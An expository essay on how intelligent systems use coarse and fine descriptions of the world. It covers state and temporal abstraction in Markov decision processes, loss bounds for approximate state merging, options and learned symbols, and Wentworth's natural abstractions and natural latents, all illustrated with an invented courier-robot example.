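# How intelligent systems move between coarse and fine descriptions of the world

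## What it means to describe the same thing at two levels

In the study of intelligent systems, abstraction means using a description that leaves out or merges some of the detail in a fuller one. For example, a kitchen table can be described as a flat surface by the window that seats four; as a top, a frame and four legs held together by screws; or as an enormous number of atoms, each with a position and a velocity. The first description is enough to set the table for dinner. Fixing a wobble requires the second, which includes the screws, and people almost never need the third.

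The more detailed of two descriptions of the same thing is the *concrete level*, and the coarser one is the *abstract level*. These terms are relative, so a description of a table's parts is abstract compared with one of its atoms and concrete compared with one of the furniture. They apply to descriptions, not to the sizes of objects. In *Levels*, the philosopher List (2019) repeats Jaegwon Kim's point that a slab of marble can't usefully be said to be at a higher level than the smaller pieces of marble in it. On List's account, one level is higher than another when the lower-level facts determine the higher-level facts, but many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level fact. For example, a table that seats four can't stop doing so unless some of its atoms move, but many of its atoms can move while it still seats four.

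An agent needs coarse descriptions because it is smaller than the world it acts in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change and has no room in her head for an accurate, detailed model of it. *Embedded World-Models* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a fully detailed model would have to include Emmy herself, so her model of herself would be as big as she is.

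An agent can be limited by computation as well as memory. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions, since these may take little space to store, but still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. A coarse description then saves computation, even if it doesn't save memory.

### A courier robot and its building

A small invented example makes the terms exact. A courier robot works on one floor of a building, laid out as a six-by-six grid of cells. Walls divide the floor into four rooms of nine cells each: north-west, north-east, south-west and south-east. A one-cell-wide doorway connects each pair of neighbouring rooms at the midpoint of their shared wall. The robot can move one cell north, south, east or west, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. It loses one point per time step and gains twenty for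 reaching the delivery desk in the far corner of the south-east room, which ends the errand.

Researchers usually write such a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation on agents that learn from rewards, gives the standard definition. An MDP has a set of states (here the 36 cells), a set of actions (the four moves), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. It also has a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so how the robot reached its cell doesn't affect where a move east will take it.

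An *abstraction map* is a rule that assigns each concrete state to one abstract state. The map from cells to rooms, written φ, reduces 36 states to four. The number of ways to assign one of four moves to each state falls much further, from 4³⁶ (about 5 × 10²¹) to 4⁴ (256). Practical planners do not try every assignment, but they also have less work to do when there are fewer states.

*Coarsening* removes detail from a description by merging states or dropping variables. *Refinement* adds detail by splitting an abstract state or filling in an abstract step. The room map cannot show whether the robot has reached the desk, but the robot can refine the map's four abstract states into five by splitting the south-east room into the desk cell and the other eight cells. It also refines its description when it replaces "go to the next room" with "east, east, south, east".

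### Step then coarsen, or coarsen then step

A good abstraction should let the agent reason at the abstract level and get the answer that the concrete level would have given. The basic test compares two routes. On one, the robot takes a real step from a cell and then looks up which room it is in. On the other, it looks up its room first and then applies an abstract rule that goes from rooms to rooms. If *f* is the concrete step and *F* the abstract one, the two routes must agree for every cell *s*:

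φ(*f*(*s*)) = *F*(φ(*s*))

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call this the commutativity condition. They apply it to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update together by one fixed rule, and require it to hold exactly from every starting arrangement. In their version, each abstract step can correspond to a fixed number of small steps, *T*.

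In the north-west room, the action "one cell east" moves the robot to the north-east room if it starts in the cell beside the east doorway. If it starts in any of the other eight cells, its position on the room map doesn't change. The test fails because the abstract rule would have to send "north-west" to two different rooms, which no function can do. Israeli and Goldenfeld likewise reject a grouping of automaton cells because the coarse rule would be multi-valued.

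An agent can hide the failure by averaging. Abel builds an abstract MDP by taking a weighted sum of what happens from each concrete state in a group. With equal weights on the nine cells, "one cell east" leads from the north-west room to the north-east room with probability 1/9. That figure is wrong for every cell in the room, since the true probability is 1 from the doorway cell and 0 from the rest. A plan based on it would allow an average of nine moves to get through the doorway, but a robot that keeps heading east from the middle row gets through in at most three, and one that does the same from either of the other rows reaches the wall and stays there. Abel accepts that a merged model can be wrong and still be useful, and a body of theorems covers how much value an agent can lose to such errors.

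The test passes if the action is instead "go through the east door", which the robot carries out in as many small moves as it needs. This action takes it from any of the nine cells in the north-west room to the north-east room, so the rule "north-west goes to north-east" is always right.

The room-level description correctly predicts where the robot ends up, but the trip takes one move from the doorway cell and four from the far corners, so the reward still depends on the starting cell. This difference matters under *bisimulation*, the usual exact test for merging states in an MDP. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) defines it as requiring merged states to have the same expected reward and the same probabilities of moving to each group of states next. The robot could meet this requirement by waiting inside the next room until four time steps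 had passed, which would make every crossing lose four points. But whenever it started beside the door, it would spend three of the four steps standing still, and that delay can outweigh the benefit of exact agreement.

Computer designers work to ensure that programmers can reason about code without considering the hardware. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that sets *c* to *a* + *b*. The value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b*, not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. Few things outside engineering offer that assurance, but a grouping that fails the exact test may still be useful. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) constructs a small task in which two merged states behave differently, so the levels cannot match exactly, and proves that the abstract task is still fully usable for hierarchical planning.

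### Coarsening states, time and variables

Going from cells to rooms is *state abstraction*, which applies an abstraction map to the states of a decision task. Going from single moves to "go through the east door" is *temporal abstraction*, which treats a sequence of small actions as one larger action. Abel calls it action abstraction and illustrates both kinds with a hiker returning to a tent. At the fine level, the hiker chooses between a slight step and a tilt of the head. At the abstract level, only changes like moving from west of the bridge to east of it count. On some accounts the two kinds of abstraction are linked, because an abstract action is whatever takes the agent from one abstract state to another, as the robot's door action does.

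An agent can also coarsen a description by choosing different variables. Suppose the robot's full state records whether the lights are on, which doubles the 36 states to 72. If the lights affect neither its movements nor its rewards, it can drop that variable and the coarser description still passes the test exactly. But if it earns a reward at the desk only for delivering the parcel, it can't drop the variable for whether it has the parcel, because that would merge states that earn different rewards. Dropping a variable merges states, but changing variables can also introduce new terms. List treats a level of description as a language together with the set of possible worlds that can be distinguished in that language. For example, "seats four" belongs to the language of furniture, and no single variable of the atomic description corresponds to it.

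Adding detail to a coarse description can break its agreement with the fine one. Abel gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. An agent's sideways position does not affect its best route, so it can keep only its distance along the hall, and the test passes. If it instead merges the cells of just one row and leaves the rest of the hall in full detail, the test fails. When the agent steps forward out of the merged row, it lands on a particular cell of the next row, and the abstract state does not record which one.

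Not every pair of descriptions can be ranked by fineness. List defines one grouping as at least as fine as another when every group in the second is a union of groups in the first. The robot's floor can be divided into four rooms or six columns. Each room contains parts of three columns, and each column runs through two rooms, so neither grouping is finer than the other, even though there are more columns than rooms.

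### Moving between the levels

A robot with both a cell map and a room map has to move information between them. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of multi-level world models in the essay from MIRI. Their example is an agent with several Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that link them. Each net describes the same world at a different level of accuracy, and limited processing power forces the agent to use the less accurate ones most of the time. They write that standard probability theory doesn't give a very good account of what the agent should do next.

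The courier robot has to decide when to switch to a more accurate model. It can cross the building using only the room map until a trolley blocks a doorway, or until it reaches the last room and has to find the desk. It then needs the more detailed map of cells to complete the delivery. Using that map all the time would defeat the purpose of having rooms.

The system also has to translate between models that do not match exactly. A robot halfway through a doorway has its front wheels in one room and its back wheels in another, and the room map has no entry for that position.

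Demski and Garrabrant point out that a contradiction between levels may be harmless, since everyone understands the high-level model to be an approximation, or may be a sign that one of the models needs revision. Either model could be the wrong one. If the room map counts each crossing as one step and the cell map counts anything from one to four, the difference is harmless. If the room map shows a door between the two eastern rooms and the cell map shows unbroken wall, then the floor plan is out of date or a sensor is faulty, and the robot cannot tell which from the contradiction alone.

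Demski and Garrabrant think it fair to say that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. They see this as an advantage because people can keep their values when their knowledge of the low level changes radically. An engineer could replace the robot's 36 cells with 144 smaller ones, and the errand would still be to get a parcel to the desk. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what should happen to values when the high level changes.

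### Settled beforehand or made in use

Accounts of abstraction differ over when abstractions are formed. On a *fixed-scheme account*, the abstraction is settled before the agent uses it and stays the same in use. The engineer gives the courier robot the four-room map, and the robot plans every errand with it. On a *process account*, the agent forms and revises its abstractions while it perceives, plans or acts. The robot might start by treating the whole floor as one state and split it when a delivery goes wrong, or it might make a new grouping for each parcel.

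Abel uses Giunchiglia and Walsh's definition of abstraction as "the process of mapping a representation of a problem onto a new representation", which is compatible with either view. Abel then studies the map, a function φ from states to abstract states, chosen because it is about the simplest object that allows analysis.

An engineer can check a fixed map once, before anything depends on it. A map that the robot revises can suit an errand nobody foresaw, but each revision takes time and may invalidate the last check. The distinction can also depend on how the system is described, because the rule a robot uses to redraw its groups may itself never change. The two accounts differ on whether the assignment of cells to groups stays fixed while the robot works.

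Many real systems combine pre-specified and adaptive abstractions. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) sorts methods for merging states into these two types, then describes an algorithm that updates its estimates often in a reduced space and occasionally in the full one. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, defines a family of abstractions by one fixed formula, with a setting for how much detail to keep. The agent starts with a coarse description and turns the setting up as it learns.

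Rosas also says that researchers know a good deal about how to build abstractions and comparatively little about how to adjust them during learning. He has some reason to overstate this gap, since he is introducing a method to fill it. But he names several earlier methods that refine abstractions during learning, and says he knows of none that adjusts states and actions together.

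## The view that abstraction is a fixed map from detailed states to coarse ones

A map that never changes can require the least computing of any kind of abstraction, because it is built once and used on every later errand. If the engineer spends an hour of computing on the courier robot's room map and the map saves one second of planning per errand, the savings equal the hour after 3,600 errands. A map that the robot redraws for each parcel has to save at least as much computing time on that parcel as it took to draw.

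Abel measured how much a state abstraction shortens planning with value iteration, a method that recalculates the value of every state until the values stop changing. Across four kinds of task, the plans were equally good with and without the abstraction. Planning time fell sharply on two of the tasks and less on the other two. One of the first two was a floor of four rooms whose cells had colours. The agent could repaint the floor, but colour never affected where it could go or what it earned, so the map could drop it.

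A fixed map can also come with a proof that the best plan made with it is the best plan in the building, or falls short by at most a stated amount. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the merged states have in common.

### Five tests for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted maps into five types. Each type has a test that two states must pass before the map may merge them. Several of the tests use *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking that action and then following a given policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state).

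The same three researchers, Walsh, Li and Littman, restate what each type allows in a later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Their results cover both planning with a known model and Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error without a model.

| Type | What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (φ_model) | The reward for each action and the chance of moving to each abstract state | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
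| Values under every policy (φ_Qπ) | The Q-value of each action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Values under the best policy (φ_Q*) | The Q-value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Best action and its value (φ_a*) | The best action and the Q-value of that action | Optimal | May not converge unless the agent explores by a fixed policy; the learned values still point to the best actions |
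| Best action only (φ_π*) | The best action | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

Any map that passes one test in the table also passes every test below it, so the lower types allow more merging. The model test at the top is bisimulation. The room map failed it because crossing a room takes longer from some cells than from others.

Two cells in the robot's building show how the types differ. The north-east corner of the south-west room and the centre of the north-east room are both five moves from the desk, and the best move from either is south. A map can merge the two cells if it preserves only the best action and its value, but not if it preserves the value of every action. Moving east has a different value in each cell, because it wastes one step in the first, where the robot hits a wall, and two in the second, where it moves away from the door.

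Merging by best action alone fails less obviously, because the abstract states can still express the best policy but planning in the abstract model may not find it. Suppose the robot reaches a fork with a short corridor on the left and a long one on the right, and the best move in every corridor cell is "forward". The map may merge both corridors into one abstract state. Both turns then lead to the same abstract state, so the planner has no reason to prefer the short corridor, even though the map still allows the best policy (turn left, then keep going forward). Abel can list a value loss of zero for this type because he measures loss by the best policy that the abstract states can express.

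Walsh and colleagues compare three of the types on a small grid task with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The map that preserved all optimal Q-values kept the coordinates and the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depended on the current colour. The map that preserved the best action and its value kept only the coordinates. The map that preserved only the best action kept one coordinate, and planning with it gave a suboptimal policy. They conclude that preserving the best action and its value gives the smallest abstract models in which planning is certain to find an optimal policy.

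### What a useful map has to do

Abel sets three requirements for an abstraction, any two of which are trivial to meet: it should be easy to create, make planning or learning faster, and leave the agent able to find a near-optimal policy.

For example, the engineer could leave all 36 cells as they are, which takes no work and loses no value but saves no planning. Merging the whole building into one state with one action also takes no work and makes planning instant, but the robot will not deliver anything. The engineer could also solve the entire task first and then group the cells by their best action. This produces a small map that can express the best policy, but it saves no planning because the task has already been solved.

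This last problem affects every test that depends on optimal values or optimal actions, since finding them usually means solving the task. The exact tests also have little to offer where no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. In an experiment in Abel's dissertation, an exact test on Q-values merged no states in randomly generated tasks with 100 states.

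### The price of merging states that are only roughly alike

The alternative is to merge states that are similar and put a limit on the damage. Suppose a map merges two states only if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. Let *V\**(*s*) be the value of starting in state *s* and acting optimally, and let *V*^φ(*s*) be the value of starting there and following the best policy for the abstract model. Abel proves that for every state *s*:

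*V\**(*s*) − *V*^φ(*s*) ≤ 2ε·RMax / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and RMax is the largest reward for one step. The derivation uses a scale on which RMax is 1, and it has three steps:

1. The abstract model averages over merged states, which puts its Q-values off by at most ε at each step. Later errors count for less because of the discount, so the total error is at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The planner may undervalue the best action by that amount and overvalue another by as much. The action it picks can therefore be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ).
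3. The agent may make such a choice at every step. Adding up the discounted losses divides by 1 − γ once more.

To apply the bound to a numerical example, suppose the courier robot runs one errand after another from the north-west room. Each errand counts as one time step and scores between 0 and 1, and afterwards the robot parks at random in one of the room's nine cells. One cell has a charger. Leaving at once scores 0.900 from any cell. Trying to plug in first scores 0.905 from the charger's cell and 0.895 from the other eight, where the robot wastes time and gains no charge.

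The next parking place is random whatever the robot does, so the cells' Q-values differ only by the score for the current errand. The Q-values are equal for leaving at once and differ by 0.01 for plugging in, so ε is 0.01 if the map merges all nine cells. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 × 0.01 × 1 / 0.1² = 2. The most any robot could score on this scale is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so using the map reduces the score by at most a fifth of that.

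The true loss is much smaller. With equal weights on the nine cells, plugging in yields about 0.896 on average, so the abstract plan is always to leave at once. The robot then loses 0.005 whenever it is parked at the charger. If it starts there, it loses an expected 0.005 on the first errand and another 0.005 over all later ones. The total is 0.01, and the bound is 200 times as large.

If the robot gives more weight to the future, the guarantee becomes useless. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss rises to 200, although no robot could earn more than 100 and the true loss is still only 0.06. In general, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

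Abel's experiments show that the actual loss depends heavily on the task. In Taxi, a standard test in which an agent drives passengers around a grid, he could merge some states without losing any value when ε was between 0.02 and 0.025. Above that, performance dropped suddenly. Abel explains that the agent gets no reward unless it reaches its goal, so losing one essential detail can leave it with no reward at all. In the randomly generated tasks, many policies were nearly as good as the best one, and value declined smoothly as ε grew.

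Finding the smallest map of this kind is also NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Cell A may be within ε of cell B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are too far apart to merge, so the grouping depends on which pair is merged first. Abel instead divides the range of Q-values into buckets of width *d* and merges states whose values fall into the same bucket for every action. A program can build this map by comparing each pair of states, and the same loss bound holds with *d* in place of ε. The map can be larger, though, by a factor of up to 2 for each available action, or up to 16 for a robot with four moves.

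### Actions that last more than one step

An agent that plans with a room map needs actions that are equally coarse, such as "go through the east door". Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave such actions a standard form, the *option*, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy the agent follows while it lasts, and a probability of stopping in each state the agent reaches.

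The robot may start the option "go through the east door" in any of the nine cells of the north-west room. The policy is to head for the middle row and then east. The option stops with probability 1 in the north-east room and 0 anywhere else. The policy is closed-loop, meaning that each move depends on where the robot is, so the option still works if someone pushes the robot a cell off course. A fixed list of moves such as "east, east, south, east" would take the robot into a wall after such a push.

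To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict the reward it will receive while the option runs and the state in which the option will end. In the usual model, which Abel sets out, both predictions include the discount for the time the option takes. With γ = 0.9, arriving in the north-east room has a weight of 0.9 if the robot starts beside the door and about 0.66 if it starts four moves away. The agent can then compare options of different lengths with much the same methods it uses for single moves.

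Options can also hurt performance. If the agent keeps its four moves and adds options, it has more to choose from at every step, which can slow learning. If it keeps only the options, it may lose access to good policies. For example, a courier with only door options could reach the south-east room but not the desk.

An agent can use options without merging any states, and Sutton and colleagues derive their results without committing to any form of state abstraction. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) identify pairings of state abstractions and options that are guaranteed to keep a near-optimal policy available.

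### Skills that determine the symbols

So far an engineer has had to choose the abstract states. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, show that a given set of high-level actions, or skills, determines which symbols an agent needs to plan with them. The agent needs symbols for the conditions under which each skill can run and for its effects, and these symbols are also sufficient.

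A planner needs symbols to check that each skill in a plan can run. Suppose the courier robot's plan is to go through the east door, go through the south door and hand over the parcel. The planner checks that the first skill can run in every state the robot might start in. It then works out which states that skill could leave the robot in, checks that the second skill can run in all of them, and continues to the end of the plan. The planner needs a symbol for having the parcel if the handover skill works only with a parcel on board, but it doesn't need one for the lights if no skill depends on them or changes them.

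*From Skills to Symbols*, a later and longer treatment, describes this calculation as a series of operations on sets of states. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2015), in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, replace the sets with probability distributions so the planner can calculate a plan's chance of success. They had an agent acquire such symbols in a computer game.

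The result helps the fixed-scheme account because it removes much of the guesswork from designing the map. An agent with a settled set of skills can work out its symbols from what those skills require and do. But the map stays fixed only as long as the skills do. If an engineer gives the robot an arm that can flick switches, it will need a symbol for the lights. *Learning Portable Representations* also criticizes symbols learned this way for being tied to the task in which the agent learned them.

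### When the next task needs what the map left out

The main objection to fixed maps in general is that a map proved safe for one task can omit details that another task needs. A courier robot whose description leaves out the lights can deliver parcels for years without trouble. If someone then asks it to find lamps left on overnight, its plans can't distinguish a lit room from a dark one, because both have the same abstract state. The proof that the map was safe applied only to deliveries. Even the strictest of the five tests compares rewards, and the new task has different rewards.

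A map that seems intuitive can also work badly. In one of Abel's experiments, agents learned to reach goals in a 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. When he gave them a hand-made map with one abstract state per room, learning was, in his word, "devastated". Such a map makes an agent use the same rule for choosing a move in every cell of a room, but the right move toward a doorway depends on the cell.

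One reply is to build the map for a known family of tasks. Abel's method solves a sample of tasks from the family and merges only the states that are alike in nearly all of them. On the coloured floor, agents with these maps learned faster than agents without them. The larger floor had no colours and little irrelevant detail to remove. There, the maps reduced about 200 states to about 150 and made almost no difference to learning.

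Abel also calculates that the method needs at least ln(2/δ)/ε² tasks, where δ is the permitted chance of error and ε is now the permitted error in estimating how often two states are alike. With both set to 0.1, as in his experiments, this comes to 300 tasks, and someone has to solve all of them before the map exists. The guarantee is also weak, because it allows an average loss of 3δ times the maximum value, or 30 per cent of that value, on top of the loss that the map would cause in a single task. Abel warns that the loss could be high, though he expects it to be lower in practice because the bound isn't tight.

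Walsh and colleagues are more cautious. They solve a set of source tasks and keep every variable that matters in any of them. With enough source tasks, planning in a new task from the family is still optimal for every type of map except the one that preserves only the best action. They call the time needed to discover the maps "admittedly daunting" but justify it by the savings on later tasks. They also accept that the chosen variables may not be enough if there are few source tasks or the new task is rare. Checking the lamps would be such a case for a robot whose source tasks were all deliveries.

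Jong and Stone try to reduce the work of finding abstractions by discovering them in easy tasks and transferring them to hard ones. They do this because discovering a task's structure is harder than learning a policy for it, so an agent with only one task would be better off just learning the policy.

A fixed map that is safe for every task can leave out less detail as the range of tasks widens. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the aim of building one agent that can work in homes, supermarkets, offices and laboratories. Few details of a room are irrelevant to everything people might want done in all those places, so a single map that is safe for every task would merge very few detailed states.

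### Maps learned from experience

An agent can also choose its map from its own data. A coarse map gives a model that stays inaccurate however much data the agent collects, while a fine one leaves the agent with too few observations of each state. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) uses a statistical test to choose between candidate maps. The method's guarantee holds even when data is limited, but it requires assumptions about the candidates.

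Learning can fail even with a good map. Abel gives an example with three states in a row, where the agent can move left, move right or stay. Staying in the last state earns the full reward, and staying in either of the others earns 0.001. The map merges the first two states, but the agent can still follow the best policy, which is to go right and then stay at the end. The agent learns with R-Max, an algorithm that tries every action a set number of times before it relies on its model. If it starts in the first state and tries left, right and stay in rotation, it moves back and forth between the first two states and never reaches the last. The model it learns therefore has zero probability of leaving the merged state, so the agent settles for 0.001 a step indefinitely.

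One difficulty is that the abstract model can change while the map stays the same. When its policy changes, the agent divides its time differently among the concrete states, so the averages for each abstract state shift. Researchers have since proved performance guarantees for R-Max with an abstract model, using statistics that allow for dependence between the agent's observations.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, show that a compact representation learned from an agent's behaviour may not represent how the environment would respond to other behaviour. In their example, a hidden switch is either on or off. One action resets it at random and the other holds it in place, and the agent gets an unreliable reading after each action. An agent that may hold the switch for any length of time needs infinitely many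 states to summarise what it has seen, because a longer run of readings can always leave it with a new degree of confidence. A controller that resets the switch after one or two holds needs only finitely many. A map learned from that controller's records could therefore predict its future readings correctly without adequately modelling a long hold.

The example is deliberately small and doesn't show how often trained systems have this problem, but it extends the objection about new tasks to new habits. A courier that has always left by the east door may have learned a compact map that is accurate for all its trips so far but useless for the south door. It can collect data on other routes, which takes time and may require rebuilding the map. Otherwise it has to give up the fixed map, for instance by splitting abstract states during search or by choosing a new representation for each errand.

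## The view that the world itself picks out the right summaries

A map made for deliveries can leave out lamps, but then it won't help anyone find them. One way to avoid this problem is to look for summaries that answer many questions. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, holds that some summaries do this because of how the world is structured, so different minds studying the same system should tend to find the same ones. He calls these summaries *natural abstractions*.

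Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a container, which has an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity. *What is Abstraction?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes the gas using only its temperature, its volume and the number of molecules of each type. If the gas is near equilibrium, these few numbers are enough to predict its pressure and other large-scale measurements very precisely, without tracking individual molecules.

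Wentworth defines an abstract model relative to a set of queries, which are questions about the concrete system. The smallest such model keeps only the information relevant to those queries. He points out that this definition is too permissive by itself, because anyone could call anything an abstraction of anything else by choosing only the queries it can be used to answer.

Wentworth therefore also requires a natural abstraction to serve a large set of queries that can all be answered with roughly the same information. The gas meets this requirement because one short list of numbers covers almost every large-scale question about it. A shelf of a hundred unrelated parcels fails because, although their total weight determines whether the shelf will hold, answering a question about any one parcel requires a fact about that parcel. This difference depends on the gas and the shelf, not on who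 is asking, which is why he describes natural abstractions as "a property of the territory".

### Why different minds might find the same summaries

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth splits his hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of agent converge on roughly the same abstractions, those abstractions are mostly the ones humans use, and they come mostly from information that is still relevant far from its source.

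The third claim is supposed to explain the first. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse could never predict the effects of each hair's movement, because noise swamps them almost at once, but it could predict some effects of the cat's position and direction. An animal with quite different goals would also need to know where the cat was going and could ignore the hairs.

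Wentworth's *telephone theorem* gives this view a mathematical form for chains in which each stage affects only the next, as in the children's game of passing on a whispered message. Information about the first stage can't increase along the chain, and the only information that survives over an unlimited distance is information that the stages pass on almost perfectly. For example, if each player gets a yes-or-no answer wrong 1 per cent of the time, the hundredth player has the right answer only about 57 per cent of the time, little better than a guess.

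Wentworth also appeals to how children learn words. A one-megabyte image contains about eight million bits, so there are about 2^8,000,000 possible images. A child who had to learn "apple" as an arbitrary way of sorting them would need a label for nearly every one, but children manage with one or two examples. They must already have a short list of things a word could mean. This is good evidence that humans share such a list, but much weaker evidence about other minds, since humans may share it only because their brains are alike. Chan and colleagues have the same reservation about psychological evidence in general.

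Good performance alone doesn't require minds to share abstractions. Wentworth concedes in the interview that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and still behave optimally with nothing recognisable in between. He expects shared concepts to come from other pressures, such as the need for strategies that still work when the data change a little.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

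A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain what is observed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use latent variables to define natural summaries precisely. For a system with two observable parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, a candidate summary Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*, which means that the parts are independent given the summary, Λ. Once you know Λ, seeing one part doesn't help you predict the other.

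*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second is *redundancy*: either part is enough to work out the summary, even if the other is missing. There are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Suppose the courier robot's parcel has a label and a receipt printed with the same tracking number, and each has its own random creases. The tracking number is a natural latent over the two pieces of paper. Anyone can read it off either one (redundancy), and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about the receipt from the label (mediation). "The tracking number and the creases on the label" fails redundancy, because the receipt doesn't show the label's creases. The first digit of the tracking number fails mediation, because the two papers still share the other digits.

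Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Even a small chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the whole gas's temperature, provided it contains very many molecules. Chunks that aren't too close together are roughly independent given that temperature, because the chaotic motion of the molecules wipes out any finer connection between them.

Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and accounts for everything they have in common.

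In the March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker redundancy condition for systems with many parts. It required only that the summary could be recovered equally well with any one part removed. A thousand rolls of a biased die approximately meet this condition, because any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of the bias. The September version requires each part to be enough by itself to recover the summary, and a single roll is not enough to estimate the bias. The rolls can approximately meet the September condition if the first 500 are treated as one part and the last 500 as the other.

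### Two batches of coin flips

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The coin has a fixed bias (its chance of landing heads), and before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches. When Carol doesn't know the bias, her prediction for the second batch depends strongly on the first. She expects 500 heads before she has seen anything, and about 700 if the first batch had 700. Once she knows that the bias is 0.7, she expects 700 heads in the second batch whatever happened in the first.

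The bias meets the redundancy condition only roughly. With a bias of 0.7, a batch will usually have between 670 and 730 heads, so each batch gives the bias to within about three percentage points. The estimates from the two batches will be close but seldom identical.

Carol could instead record only which side came up more often in a batch, which is the median if heads count as 1 and tails as 0. Redundancy then holds much better, because the same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. But mediation fails badly. If Carol knows only that both batches had more heads than tails, she expects about 750 heads in the second. Learning that the first had 900 heads would raise that estimate to about 900.

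Wentworth and Lorell measure how well redundancy holds for the winning side by calculating how uncertain the first batch's winner is to someone who has seen only the second. The average is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. The winner is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06, and the doubt is then about one bit.

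The two conditions trade off against each other. Carol could round the bias to the nearest tenth or hundredth. With finer rounding, one batch adds less information about the other, but the batches are more likely to point to different values. Longer batches ease the problem because each gives a more precise estimate.

### When one agent's summary translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any summary that mediates between the parts determines any summary that is redundant across them. For the exact case, let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant summary. *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λ′, so *f*₁(*X*₁) always equals *f*₂(*X*₂). Given Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ′ has just one possible value for each value of Λ.

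They apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world. They may disagree about everything else.
- They divide what they observe into those two parts in the same way.
- Each agent's latent variable mediates between the parts, so it explains all of the connection between them.

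Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half follows from the first result, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob takes the raw data *X*₁ as his latent. That counts as a mediator, because someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ from seeing *X*₁ again. He could equally well use *X*₂. Alice's latent has to be a function of his in both cases, so *X*₁ and *X*₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

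If two agents both use natural latents, each can work out the other's. A natural latent is also the smallest summary that mediates between the parts and the largest that is redundant across them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is why many learners would find it. A system that can pass along little information would tend towards the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with losing some inputs would tend towards what is redundant. They offer this as an intuition, without proving it. They also hope scientists could use natural latents to find concepts that will survive a change of theory.

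The approximate version extends the theorem to gases and coins, where the conditions rarely hold exactly. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε_med bits and Alice's falls short of redundancy by ε_red bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent is uncertain about Alice's by at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits. If Bob keeps track of the coin's bias and Alice of the first batch's winner, the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.058, so the bound is about 0.12 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful. Alice's summary is redundant but not natural, and this direction of the theorem requires only redundancy. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, which is another reason to group a thousand rolls into two batches.

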